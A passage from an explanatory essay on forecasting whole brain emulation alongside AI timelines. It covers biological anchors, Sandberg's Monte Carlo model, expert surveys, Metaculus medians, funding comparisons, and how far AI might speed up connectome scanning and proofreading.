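The disagreement matters less because the horizon grows quickly. The table starts from METR's 27 hours and counts only working hours.

| Suggested threshold | Working hours | Doublings from 27 hours | Time at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 80 | 1.6 | 6 months |
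| Three months | 500 | 4.2 | 15 months |
| One year | 2,000 | 6.2 | 22 months |

The highest threshold is 25 times the lowest, but using one instead of the other moves the forecast date by only about 17 months. If forecasters were wrong by the same factor about how much brain activity they need to record, and recording capacity kept doubling every 3.6 years, the date would move by about 17 years.

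A model could pass all three thresholds on checkable tasks and still do a job poorly, so these times are not forecasts of human-level AI. For emulation, the threshold for neurons mapped is clear, but reaching it might not be enough to emulate a brain.

### Money and people

Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues think the total is probably no more than 5,000 even with overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software. AI investment is hundreds of billions of dollars a year. BRAIN CONNECTS, the American programme behind most of the mouse mapping, averages $30 million a year. If AI receives $300 billion a year, that is 10,000 times as much.

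Grants in neuroscience are also small compared with the price of equipment. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) describes a new US programme for studying brain circuits that requires teams of three to six investigators and offers around $1 million a year. A single 61-beam microscope costs about four times one year's funding. The National Institutes of Health announced the programme on 31 August and gave scientists 38 days to apply. Zanichelli and colleagues think that specialised startups and focused research organisations (nonprofits set up to finish one large technical project) may suit emulation better than academic laboratories, if they have reliable long-term funding.

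Emulation would be cheap compared with AI. Schons thinks about $100 million could pay for an industrial pipeline producing recordings and connectomes from insects or young fish. If that led to a working emulation, he would expect the first convincing mouse model to cost about $1 billion and the first human one tens of billions. AI investment of $300 billion a year amounts to $1 billion about every 29 hours.

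A large donation could therefore make progress towards emulation faster than past trends suggest. Suppose a laboratory has four microscopes, each able to image an eightieth of a mouse brain per year. Scanning the whole brain would take 20 years, and finishing in one year would require 80 microscopes, or 20 times the laboratory's present capacity. If capacity grew fivefold per decade, the historical rate for experimental data on the brain, reaching that level would take about 19 years. But a donor could buy the other 76 microscopes for about $300 million, at $4 million each, and the laboratory would reach the same capacity as soon as it installed and staffed them.

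Among the other trends, more money would speed up connectomics more than brain recording. A donor could hire thousands of connectome proofreaders, though they would need training. Recording is harder to speed up because brain tissue scatters light, which more funding can't change. A funding boom might therefore complete a mouse connectome decades ahead of the trend but bring whole-brain recordings of mice only slightly closer.

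The trends could also slow down. In such a small field, one cancelled programme or the departure of a few specialists can delay a project by years, and extrapolating from past results would not predict the delay.

AI trends depend on money as well. According to Epoch AI figures reported by Astral Codex Ten, the physical compute used for training is growing 3.6-fold a year through higher spending, cheaper computation and longer training runs. Spending can't grow much faster than the economy forever. But AI has paying customers and many large investors, so no single funder controls its pace the way one could control emulation's.

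### The brain's computing power

Forecasters in both fields have used as an indicator the number of operations per second a computer would need to match a human brain. For emulation, this number determines how powerful a computer the copy needs. AI forecasters have used it to guess how much computation human-level intelligence takes by any method.

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated decades ago when hardware would match the brain. Both recognised that a fast computer doesn't come with the right software, and they had further arguments about where the software would come from.

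Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, examined the hardware estimate in much more detail. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive, and consulted more than 30 experts. He considered four methods:

- count the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform its tasks;
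- find a part of the brain that software can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up;
- work out an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the least energy that physics allows for computation;
- estimate how much information the parts of the brain send to one another.

Carlsmith gave most weight to the first method. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives about 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 spikes per second. If each spike arriving at a synapse takes 1 to 50 operations to model, the brain's total is between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second, a range Carlsmith found plausible throughout. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

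Carlsmith's central estimate is about 14,000 times lower than the 14 exaflops needed to update a five-compartment emulation at every step. The two estimates don't conflict, because Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks, and a program can perform those tasks without reproducing how each synapse works.

In 2020 a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could do 10^14 operations a second, and the Fugaku supercomputer could do about 4 × 10^17. So there were computers that met Carlsmith's central estimate, but no human-level AI. He cautioned that a machine also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it, and that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Training one image-recognition network took about 10^19 operations, a billion times the 10^10 or so it needed to classify a picture.

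### From running a brain to training an AI

Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague, used his estimate to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Her main method had four steps:

1. Start with 10^15 operations a second for the brain, then multiply by ten because AI designs in 2020 seemed less sophisticated. This gives F, about 10^16.
2. Estimate the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) from the ratio in existing neural networks. This gives P, about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses.
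3. Use trends from smaller models to estimate how many training examples a model of that size needs. The formula is K × P^α, where K and α come from research on how AI models scale.
4. Multiply by H, the "effective horizon", which is how many seconds of experience the model needs to tell whether a change has made it better or worse.

The result is

training operations = F × H × K × P^α

The horizon, H, was her biggest source of uncertainty. Raising it from one second to one year multiplies the estimated number of operations by about 32 million, and her median estimates ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations depending on H.

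Cotra also considered three "anchors" that don't follow this method exactly, and gave each possibility a weight. Epoch AI defines the lifetime anchor as the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so at 10^15 operations a second the total is roughly 10^24 operations.

| Anchor | Basis | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain as it grows up | 5% |
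| Short horizon | Neural network learning from seconds or minutes of experience | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network learning from hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Neural network learning from months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low. She then lowered the anchors' probabilities wherever they implied that existing training runs were nearly big enough, ruling out anything below 10^23 operations and partly discounting values up to 10^27. She reasoned that if 10^23 operations had been enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model.

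Finally, she projected when a company could afford enough computation, given falling prices, rising spending and better algorithms. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

### The objections, and how the forecast looks in 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach because he did not trust the anchors and expected new kinds of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* counters that most of his critique attacks assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He valued it for limiting the range of plausible dates, as the title of his *“Biological anchors” is about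 bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* suggests.

Other critics accepted the approach but doubted the inputs. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. He also noted that Cotra had spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other main input, and that the estimate relied on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for uncertain quantities that could change.

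Cotra's main error turned out to be her estimate of algorithmic progress. The paper she relied on found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a model that nobody has trained yet. According to Astral Codex Ten, her estimate was equivalent to about 30% a year, while the real rate was about 200%. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 network was an easy task.

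Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. It had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude to get from the largest training runs of 2020 to Cotra's more plausible anchors. That would take 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year but less than 12 at 10.7-fold, which would mean about 2032. (Her own median was more than 22 years away because she expected growth to slow.) John Crox, who reviewed a successor to her model in 2025, put in Epoch AI's newer figures and got 2030.

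The rest of the forecast has held up better. Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with correctly predicting that data centres would boom and that progress would be smooth enough to measure. No new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by early 2026, but he was right that Cotra's dates were too late. By 2022, she had moved her median forecast to 2040.

Cotra's training estimates are still hard to judge. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 7 × 10^28 operations with 2020's methods. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take about 5 × 10^30. Both figures are below 10^31, the lowest of her medians for neural networks, so AI in 2026 may only now be approaching the range where she expected transformative models to start.

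One badly measured input could throw off an emulation forecast, as it did Cotra's AI forecast. Cotra's model had sensible steps, but an error in one growth rate put its median about 20 years later than the updated inputs imply. The cost of a mouse connectome depends just as heavily on proofreading speed, and the best evidence for the recent 80-fold gain in that speed comes from one kind of microscope image.

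## How have forecasters turned the indicators into dates?

The first detailed dates for whole brain emulation came from a single indicator, the price of computing power. Later forecasters also tried to account for scanning and neuroscience, and their central dates for a human emulation range from the late 2040s to 2125.

### The 2008 roadmap's dates

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many operations a second a human emulation would need at each level of detail. They then extrapolated the price of computing to find the year when $1 million would buy that much computing. The amount of computing a dollar buys grows tenfold every 6.4 years in their cautious trend, based on ordinary computers, and every 3.7 years in their faster one, based on supercomputers.

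| Level of detail | Operations per second | Cautious trend | Fast trend, as published | Fast trend, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5: electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6: metabolites | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| 9: protein complexes and their locations | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 | 2070 |
| 10: single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

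The last column corrects an apparent error in the published fast dates. They seem to start from the full power of Roadrunner, a 2008 supercomputer that cost about $100 million. But $1 million would have paid for only a hundredth of that power, and starting from there adds about seven years.

Eighteen years later, the cautious trend has proved much more accurate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* implies a rental price of about $2 an hour for an H100 chip, so $1 million rents about 57 of them for a year. Together they can do 3.8 × 10^15 operations a second. The cautious formula gives 2.3 × 10^15 for 2026, while the fast one gives 7.5 × 10^17 even after the correction. The difference between renting a chip for a year and buying one can't explain why the fast formula's figure is 200 times too high.

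The memory forecast was too optimistic. Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy 8,000 terabytes by 2019, enough for a level 4 emulation. The 57 rented chips hold about 4.6 terabytes. Ordinary memory costs less than the fast kind in AI chips, but a processor takes longer to read it.

A larger budget makes the dates earlier. With $1 billion, the cautious trend reaches level 4 in 2023 and level 5 in 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. They meant these as the earliest possible dates, because emulation requires a brain scan and a way to interpret it as well as a fast enough computer. Researchers at Fudan University have since simulated 86 billion point neurons, but the simulation ran well below real-time speed and was far from being an emulation.

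### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added the missing requirements. A Monte Carlo model deals with uncertain quantities by drawing each one at random, calculating the outcome and repeating this many times. Sandberg did 100,000 runs. In each, the program

1. draws a level of detail, centred on electrophysiology and usually within about one level of it, and looks up the computing power C that it needs;
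2. draws a computing budget B between $1 million and $1 billion, with every power of ten equally likely;
3. draws a hardware trend M(t), the computing power a dollar buys in year t, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data;
4. finds the first year in which M(t) × B reaches C, when hardware is ready;
5. draws a year within the next 30 when large-scale research on scanning begins;
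6. adds a scanning time, with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10;
7. separately adds the time neuroscientists need to turn scans into working models, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

arrival = latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

In an invented run, the program draws level 5, which needs 10^22 operations a second, and a budget of $100 million, so each dollar has to buy 10^14 operations a second. Suppose a dollar buys 10^8 in 2014 and ten times as much every six years. Hardware is then ready in 2050, after six tenfold gains. Scanning research starts in 2024 and takes 12 years, until 2036. The neuroscience takes 35 years, until 2059, so it is the bottleneck and emulation arrives that year.

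In the real model, a quarter of the successful runs produced an emulation before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. The chance of one before 2040 was 2.4%. Hardware was the last of the three technologies to be ready in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The 2064 median leaves out the 20% of runs in which computers levelled off before they were powerful enough. If those runs count as failures, the chance of a human emulation doesn't reach 50% until around 2072 (interpolating between the published figures).

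### How much depends on the hardware data

Sandberg got these results from data on computing that Koh and Magee published in 2006. He also tried an older dataset from the economist William Nordhaus, and a version in which computing power grows exponentially and never levels off.

| Hardware data | Median | Middle half of runs | Hardware last | Neuroscience last | Scanning last | Never powerful enough |
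|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, S-shaped curve | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% | 35% | 8% | 20% |
| Nordhaus, S-shaped curve | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% | 51% | 17% | 51% |
| Pure exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Usually | – | – | None |

Nordhaus's data give an earlier median date for emulation but a much lower chance that it happens at all. With these data, computing power levels off sooner, so the runs that need a lot of it fail, and the median covers only the runs that need less. When the failed runs are included, the chance of emulation stays just below 50%.

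The exponential version gives late dates because its curve follows the slow long-term trend and misses the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg thought that other data and curves didn't drastically change his conclusions. That seems to understate their effect, since the choice of curve can move the median by half a century, and the choice of dataset changes which technology is most often the last to arrive.

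People still quote the 2064 date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) credits it to the 2008 roadmap, although it comes from the 2014 model. It also names scanning resolution and simulation speed as clear milestones for emulation, but microscopes have had enough resolution for decades, and a fast simulation can have random wiring. Sandberg himself described the 2014 model as largely a combination of "the author's own guesses", useful mainly for showing how different assumptions change the outcome.

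### Warning time and overshoot

The model is most useful for estimating how much notice people would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already know how to scan a brain and turn the scan into a working model, so they could emulate small animals while a human brain is still too expensive to run. Sandberg and Bostrom put a mouse at about 0.1% of the human computing requirement. Going from mouse to human would take three tenfold gains, so on the cautious trend a mouse emulation would come 19 years before a human one. A cat emulation would come about ten years before the human one, and a macaque emulation about five.

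If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, there may be almost no warning. A breakthrough could make emulations of mice and people possible at nearly the same time, perhaps after decades of little apparent progress. By then computers might be much more powerful than an emulation needs. Sandberg measures this overshoot as the number of emulations that $1 million of computing power can run on the day the first one works. He thought emulations would start to compete economically with human workers at roughly one per $1 million.

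Changing one number at a time in the invented run shows both effects. The table assumes that scanning and neuroscience become ready for mice at the same time as for people.

| Version of the run | Hardware ready | Neuroscience ready | Mouse emulation | Human emulation | Warning | Emulations per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2050 | 2059 | 2059 | 2059 | None | 0.3 |
| Neuroscience takes 15 years | 2050 | 2039 | 2039 | 2050 | 11 years | 0.01 |
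| Level 4 is detailed enough | 2026 | 2059 | 2059 | 2059 | None | 3,200 |

In Sandberg's hardware-limited runs, $1 million could never pay for more than one emulation, because the project's budget barely covered the first. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the most common overshoots were below 1,000, but a quarter of these runs reached several billion and a tenth reached 10^16. He wasn't sure how seriously to take these extreme cases. Even a moderate overshoot would matter, because the owners of the first emulation could immediately run thousands of copies, or perhaps run a few much faster than a human brain.

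If the last obstacle to human emulation is one that grows with brain size, emulations of small animals would come first and provide a warning. The computing power, scanning and proofreading required all grow with brain size. Even if neuroscientists learned tomorrow how to infer function from structure, they would still need a human connectome, and the scan alone would take at least 190,000 microscope-years with existing microscopes. Finishing it in a decade would require at least 19,000 microscopes, and people would notice an order that large. A completely unexpected human emulation is therefore unlikely in the near future. It would be more plausible if someone had already scanned a human brain by the time neuroscientists learned to infer function from structure.

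### Which assumptions no longer hold

Hardware probably delays emulation much less than Sandberg's model implies. Sandberg used the 2008 estimates, in which level 5 needs 10^22 operations a second. The newer figure for a human brain with five-compartment neurons is 14 exaflops, about 700 times lower. At the hourly rate estimated in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, running such a model for a year would cost $175 million to $700 million, already within Sandberg's range of budgets. If that speculative estimate is roughly right and this level of detail is enough, hardware is nearly ready.

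Sandberg also assumed that computers would have enough memory many years before they had enough processing power, so he modelled only processing. But memory and the links between chips now limit large simulations more than processing power does.

His assumption about scanning looks the weakest. He compared the job to the Human Genome Project and expected the first human scan about ten years after serious work began. The budget in his model covers only computing, so the cost of microscopes can never cause a run to fail. In 2026 the largest mammalian samples imaged at synaptic resolution are about one cubic millimetre, and Schons estimates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion with current equipment. Scanning and reconstruction should come last far more often than 8% of the time.

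Forecasters still have little to replace Sandberg's guess about neuroscience with. He argued that they usually estimate how long a problem will take by comparing it with similar ones, but can't know which problems are similar until it is mostly solved. Twelve years later, nobody has a trend line for progress on inferring function from structure or on plasticity.

Updating the model would therefore move the bottleneck away from hardware. The median date could move either way, because cheaper computing would make emulation earlier but slower scanning would make it later. The forecast would also be less certain, since it would depend more on the two inputs with the weakest evidence.

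### Missing bottlenecks

Alstott (2014) argued in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that emulation depends on a complex network of technologies and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of them. Even a model with three requirements may leave out a slow technology that could hold up the rest.

Leaving out requirements makes a forecast too early even when every date in it is reasonable. Suppose emulation needs three technologies, each with an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050. The chance that all three are ready is 12.5%. With ten such technologies it is about 0.1%, and each would need to be about 93% likely to give an even chance of having all ten. Real technologies aren't independent, since money or better software can speed up several at once, so the true effect is smaller, but it still makes the forecast too early.

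Alstott also showed that forecasters can find bottlenecks without precise dates. Suppose they expect one technology in 2060 and another in 2035, with a standard deviation of ten years for each. Both dates could easily be off by a decade, but the chance that the first technology arrives later is still about 96%, so researchers who want to bring emulation forward would know to work on that one.

Proofreading is an easy requirement to miss. Sandberg's model doesn't include it separately, yet it was the main cost of a mouse connectome in Wellcome's 2023 estimate. Forecasters who now extrapolate proofreading costs could overlook molecular labels in the same way. If emulation turns out to need hundreds of labels per neuron, a cheap wiring diagram won't bring it much closer.

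### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) instead surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 for *What are memories made of?* Some had published on the physical basis of memory, and the others had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated each species.

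| Species | 10% confident (median answer) | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

To count as an emulation, a system had to behave so much like the particular brain it copied that nobody could tell the two apart. Many respondents doubted that structure alone would be enough. Their median estimate was a 40% chance that someone could in theory make an emulation with the original's long-term memories from a perfectly preserved brain and recordings only from other animals of the same species. With recordings from the same animal, the median rose to 62%.

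The human date is less precise than it looks because respondents chose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Someone who thought 2112 most likely had to pick 2125. Response rates were also low, at 12% for the memory researchers and 7% for the conference group. However, the invitation didn't mention emulation, so enthusiasts had no special reason to reply.

Surprisingly, the median respondent allowed only 20 years to get from a worm to a mouse, which is about 18 doublings in neuron count, but another 60 years for the ten doublings from mouse to human. Some extra delay makes sense, because researchers can't experiment freely on living human brains. But if the respondents are right, the world would have about 60 years' warning of human emulation after the first mouse emulation.

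### Forecasts from inside the field

Schons is far more optimistic. Early in 2026 he predicted an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, in three to eight years (about 2029 to 2034). If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He based the first date on dozens of conversations with experts and on technological trends. He calls the later dates optimistic and says they could easily be off by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for humans. A 50-year delay would move the human date to the late 2090s.

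Schons's forecast differs from the neuroscientists' partly because he defines emulation differently. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals or people and to have no individual's memories.

The connectome trend supports his error bars better than his central date. Since 2020, the largest connectome has doubled in neuron count about every 2.2 years. At that pace, a mouse connectome in 2035 would be followed by a human one in about 2058, or in about 2080 at the slower pace since 1986. More money could speed this up. He expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, but he estimates that a first human connectome alone would cost $100 billion at current equipment prices, so both estimates can be right only if scanning becomes several times cheaper.

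Companies have set much earlier targets. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years at Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). He thought a project could scan every synapse within a year for under $100 million. That would buy about 25 61-beam electron microscopes, but a one-year scan would need at least 190,000 microscopes, even with a faster model. The cheapest untested design would still require about 11,000 instruments, and $100 million would buy roughly 330 of them.

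Eon Systems, the company that made the virtual fly, wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Verge. Imaging the brain by 2028 would require 40 of the fastest electron microscopes running for the full two years. Proofreading the connectome would then take about 3,700 person-years at the best claimed speed. Eon might produce a mouse model of some kind by then, but almost certainly not one with an accurate whole-brain connectome.

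### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Metaculus is a public website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to enter one. In October 2025, the median prediction for its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, from 173 forecasters. The site gave a range of 2042 to 2207, so the median is a very rough estimate.

Answers to a related question cast some doubt on how carefully people worked out these numbers. In June 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* was that running the first emulation would cost $5,306 per hour of its subjective time, with a range of $90 to $236,000. Running it for a year would cost about $46 million, so there would be no overshoot. But the estimate for 2026 is already $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. If computing keeps getting ten times cheaper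 every 6.4 years, the same model would cost less than a cent an hour by 2073.

The two medians are consistent only if computing stalls, if emulation needs far more detail than five-compartment neurons, or if the forecasters pictured a first emulation well before 2073. Only 41 people answered the question about cost, so the medians may instead reflect different groups with different views.

| Forecast | Mouse | Human | Main basis |
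|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), level 5 for $1 million, cautious trend | 2049 | 2068 | Computing prices |
| Sandberg (2014) | – | 2064 | Computing prices and personal guesses |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024 survey) | 2065 | 2125 | Neuroscientists' opinions |
| Metaculus (October 2025) | – | 2073 | Public predictions |
| Schons (2026) | 2030s | Late 2040s | Expert interviews and trends |
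| Eon Systems (2026) | 2028 | – | Company target |

The similar dates of 2064, 2068 and 2073 aren't independent evidence, because Sandberg took his computing requirements from the 2008 roadmap, and some Metaculus forecasters had probably read the roadmap, Sandberg's work or both.

### Which route forecasters expect first

Forecasts for AI built from scratch are mostly much earlier than those for whole brain emulation. In July 2026 the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range of March 2028 to October 2036. The median for a "weakly general" system, an easier standard, was September 2027. These forecasts can move quickly. A month earlier, the median for the weakly general system had been June 2028.

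In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its research done entirely by AI than by the world's best human researchers working without AI. They moved their forecasts earlier because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, an estimate outsiders can't fully check.

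Other experts expect a longer wait. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel's definition requires AI to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. This demanding standard explains some of the difference from the dates above.

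The track record suggests giving the slower forecasts somewhat less weight. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Professional-level forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Accuracy over 18 months doesn't guarantee accuracy over 20 years, but nobody can yet test emulation forecasters even this well, because so few of their predictions have reached their target dates.

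Most people who compare the two routes expect AI built from scratch to succeed well before emulation. As of October 2025, the 434 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016) gave emulation a 1% chance. An emulated human counts only if it is functioning, lasting and sane. If neither route succeeds before 2060, the question has no winner. The 1% is consistent with the separate date forecasts, because the range for emulation starts in 2042, after the range for general AI ends.

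Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, got a higher figure when they asked 67 experts which kind of computer system would be the first capable of subjective experience. The median probabilities were 50% for machine learning, 15% for a brain simulation, 10% for something else and 20% for no such system ever. Respondents who favoured machine learning pointed to the money going into it and to the disappointing record of large brain projects.

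The 15% and the 1% are compatible, because someone who doubts that machine learning systems can be conscious might expect a brain simulation to be the first conscious computer system even if it arrives decades after human-level AI.

The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known dissenter. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that, as of 2024, he expected emulated humans to arrive before other forms of cheap AGI. But he guessed only that emulation would be available within a century, so his view depends on AI taking a very long time, which AI progress since then has made much harder to believe.

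AISafety.info also gives an argument that doesn't depend on dates. Researchers trying to copy the brain would discover some of its principles, and using those in a new design would probably be easier than finishing an exact copy, just as aircraft builders learned from birds without having to reproduce one. On this view, even rapid progress in neuroscience could lead to brain-inspired AI before emulation.

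Emulation comes first in only one pairing of the central dates here, Schons's late 2040s for a human brain and the LEAP panel's 2050 for AGI. Schons's date is optimistic for emulation, and the panel's is one of the latest for AI.

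## Would faster AI progress bring brain emulation closer?

Better AI would change the pace of emulation research, so separate trend lines for AI and emulation can mislead. The neuron count of mapped connectomes must double 19 more times to reach that of a human brain, which would happen in about 2068 at the pace since 2020. If AI doubled that pace from the end of 2030, it would happen in about 2049. Anyone who expects human-level AI around 2030 therefore can't simply extend the connectome trend past that date. How much to adjust the trend depends on how much of the work AI can do.

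### What AI can speed up

Software already traces neurons, and AI systems have started writing programs that predict neural activity. Work with tissue and live animals is harder to speed up.

| Stage | Work that AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Aligning images, sharpening coarse scans | Fixing, staining and expanding tissue; building microscopes |
| Reconstruction | Tracing neurons, finding synapses, proofreading | Preparing new tissue when the images are too poor to trace |
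| Recording | Designing experiments, separating signals from noise | Breeding animals and filming them in real time |
| Modelling | Fitting parameters, writing simulation code | Growing and testing neurons to learn how they change |
| Testing | Comparing the model's behaviour with the animal's | Waiting while animals learn and age |

Schons expects AI to speed up some of this work enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole pipeline. An emulation project has dozens of interdependent steps, and any of them can fail. Chemistry and physics limit how fast the main bottlenecks can move, and many laboratory skills take years of practice. Equipment is expensive, and research on human brain tissue raises ethical questions.

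Experience so far supports his view. Hundreds of scientists took six years to map a fly's brain even with AI tools, according to the McGovern Institute at MIT, and researchers expect a mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years. But the tracing software still needed people to correct its work, so this is weak evidence about what much better AI could do.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the overall gain when only some of the work gets faster. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, then

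total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose an emulation would take 30 years without further AI progress, with each step following the last, and AI could do 80% of the work ten times faster. The 24 years of work that AI can help with would shrink to 2.4 and the other 6 years would not change, so the project would take 8.4 years, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its share a thousand times faster, the project would still take just over 6 years.

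| Share of the work AI can speed up | Project length if AI is 10 times faster | If AI is 1,000 times faster | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5 years | 15 years | 2 |
| 80% | 8.4 years | 6 years | 5 |
| 95% | 4.4 years | 1.5 years | 20 |

The same formula applies to costs. In Wellcome's estimate for a mouse connectome, proofreading accounts for 86 to 95% of the total cost. PATHFINDER would reduce that work about 27-fold relative to Wellcome's baseline, making the whole project 6 to 12 times cheaper. Even if proofreading were free, the project would be only 7 to 20 times cheaper.

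Schons gives good reasons to expect a limit on how much AI could speed up emulation, but nobody has measured f, the share of the work that AI could accelerate, so the limit could be high or low. His date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, is about 22 years away. At best, AI could cut that to 11 years if f is 50%, or to between four and five years if f is 80%.

The fraction isn't fixed either. A well-funded project can shorten the scan by buying more microscopes, and software such as ZoomSEM could shorten it further. But even ten times the budget would not make cells mature faster.

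### How long emulation might take after AGI

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives the most detailed estimate of this minimum time. The essay appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2026 under the username djbinder. The author appears to be Damon Binder, based on the matching career in MATS's *Damon Binder*. He is a biosecurity researcher with a doctorate in physics who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

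Binder asks how long a human emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow, and describes three steps:

1. Learn the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change with experience (3–12 months). Laboratories would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, then fix them and measure their molecules. Each batch takes one to three months to mature, and Binder allows for two to four batches.
2. Scan a mouse brain, emulate it and check its behaviour (2–4 months).
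3. Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain (2–4 months).

Most of these steps have to happen in order, since nobody would want to destroy a human brain before the method had worked on a mouse. The steps add up to 7 to 20 months. Binder's own estimate is about six months if nearly everything works the first time, and quite possibly more than a year.

The estimate assumes that AI makes proofreading essentially free. The computing would be affordable, at about $600,000. With an efficient tracing method, segmenting a human brain would take about 10^24 operations, or 33 years on one H100 chip at $2 an hour. Most of the remaining cost would be for microscopes and laboratory work. The table gives Binder's figures for a one-year scan with expansion microscopy, and four times those figures for a three-month scan.

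| | One-year scan | Three-month scan |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopes | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| Microscope components | $0.8–1.6 billion | $3.2–6.4 billion |
| Staff to process tissue | 1,000–2,000 | 4,000–8,000 |

Nobody has yet built these microscopes, which would have to combine ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's sharpness. Binder starts from LICONN's rate, at which a human brain would take about 900,000 scope-years, and divides by 56 because ExA-SPIM records voxels 56 times as fast. The faster of the two 24-fold designs that Collins and colleagues considered would need about 373,000 scope-years, 23 times as many as Binder assumes, so a three-month scan would take 1.5 million microscopes. The untested design with dissolving gel would need only 11,000 scope-years, so Binder's figure isn't impossible. But manufacturers currently make only a few hundred research microscopes of these types a year.

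The staffing estimate is also rough. It assumes the brain is cut into 1.2 million one-millimetre cubes, but expansion protocols typically start with much thinner slices, which could require much more handling. Another mistake in the appendix makes the job look harder by overstating the gel's volume a thousandfold. Binder says an expanded cube would measure 16 centimetres on a side, but a one-millimetre cube expanded 16-fold would measure 1.6 centimetres.

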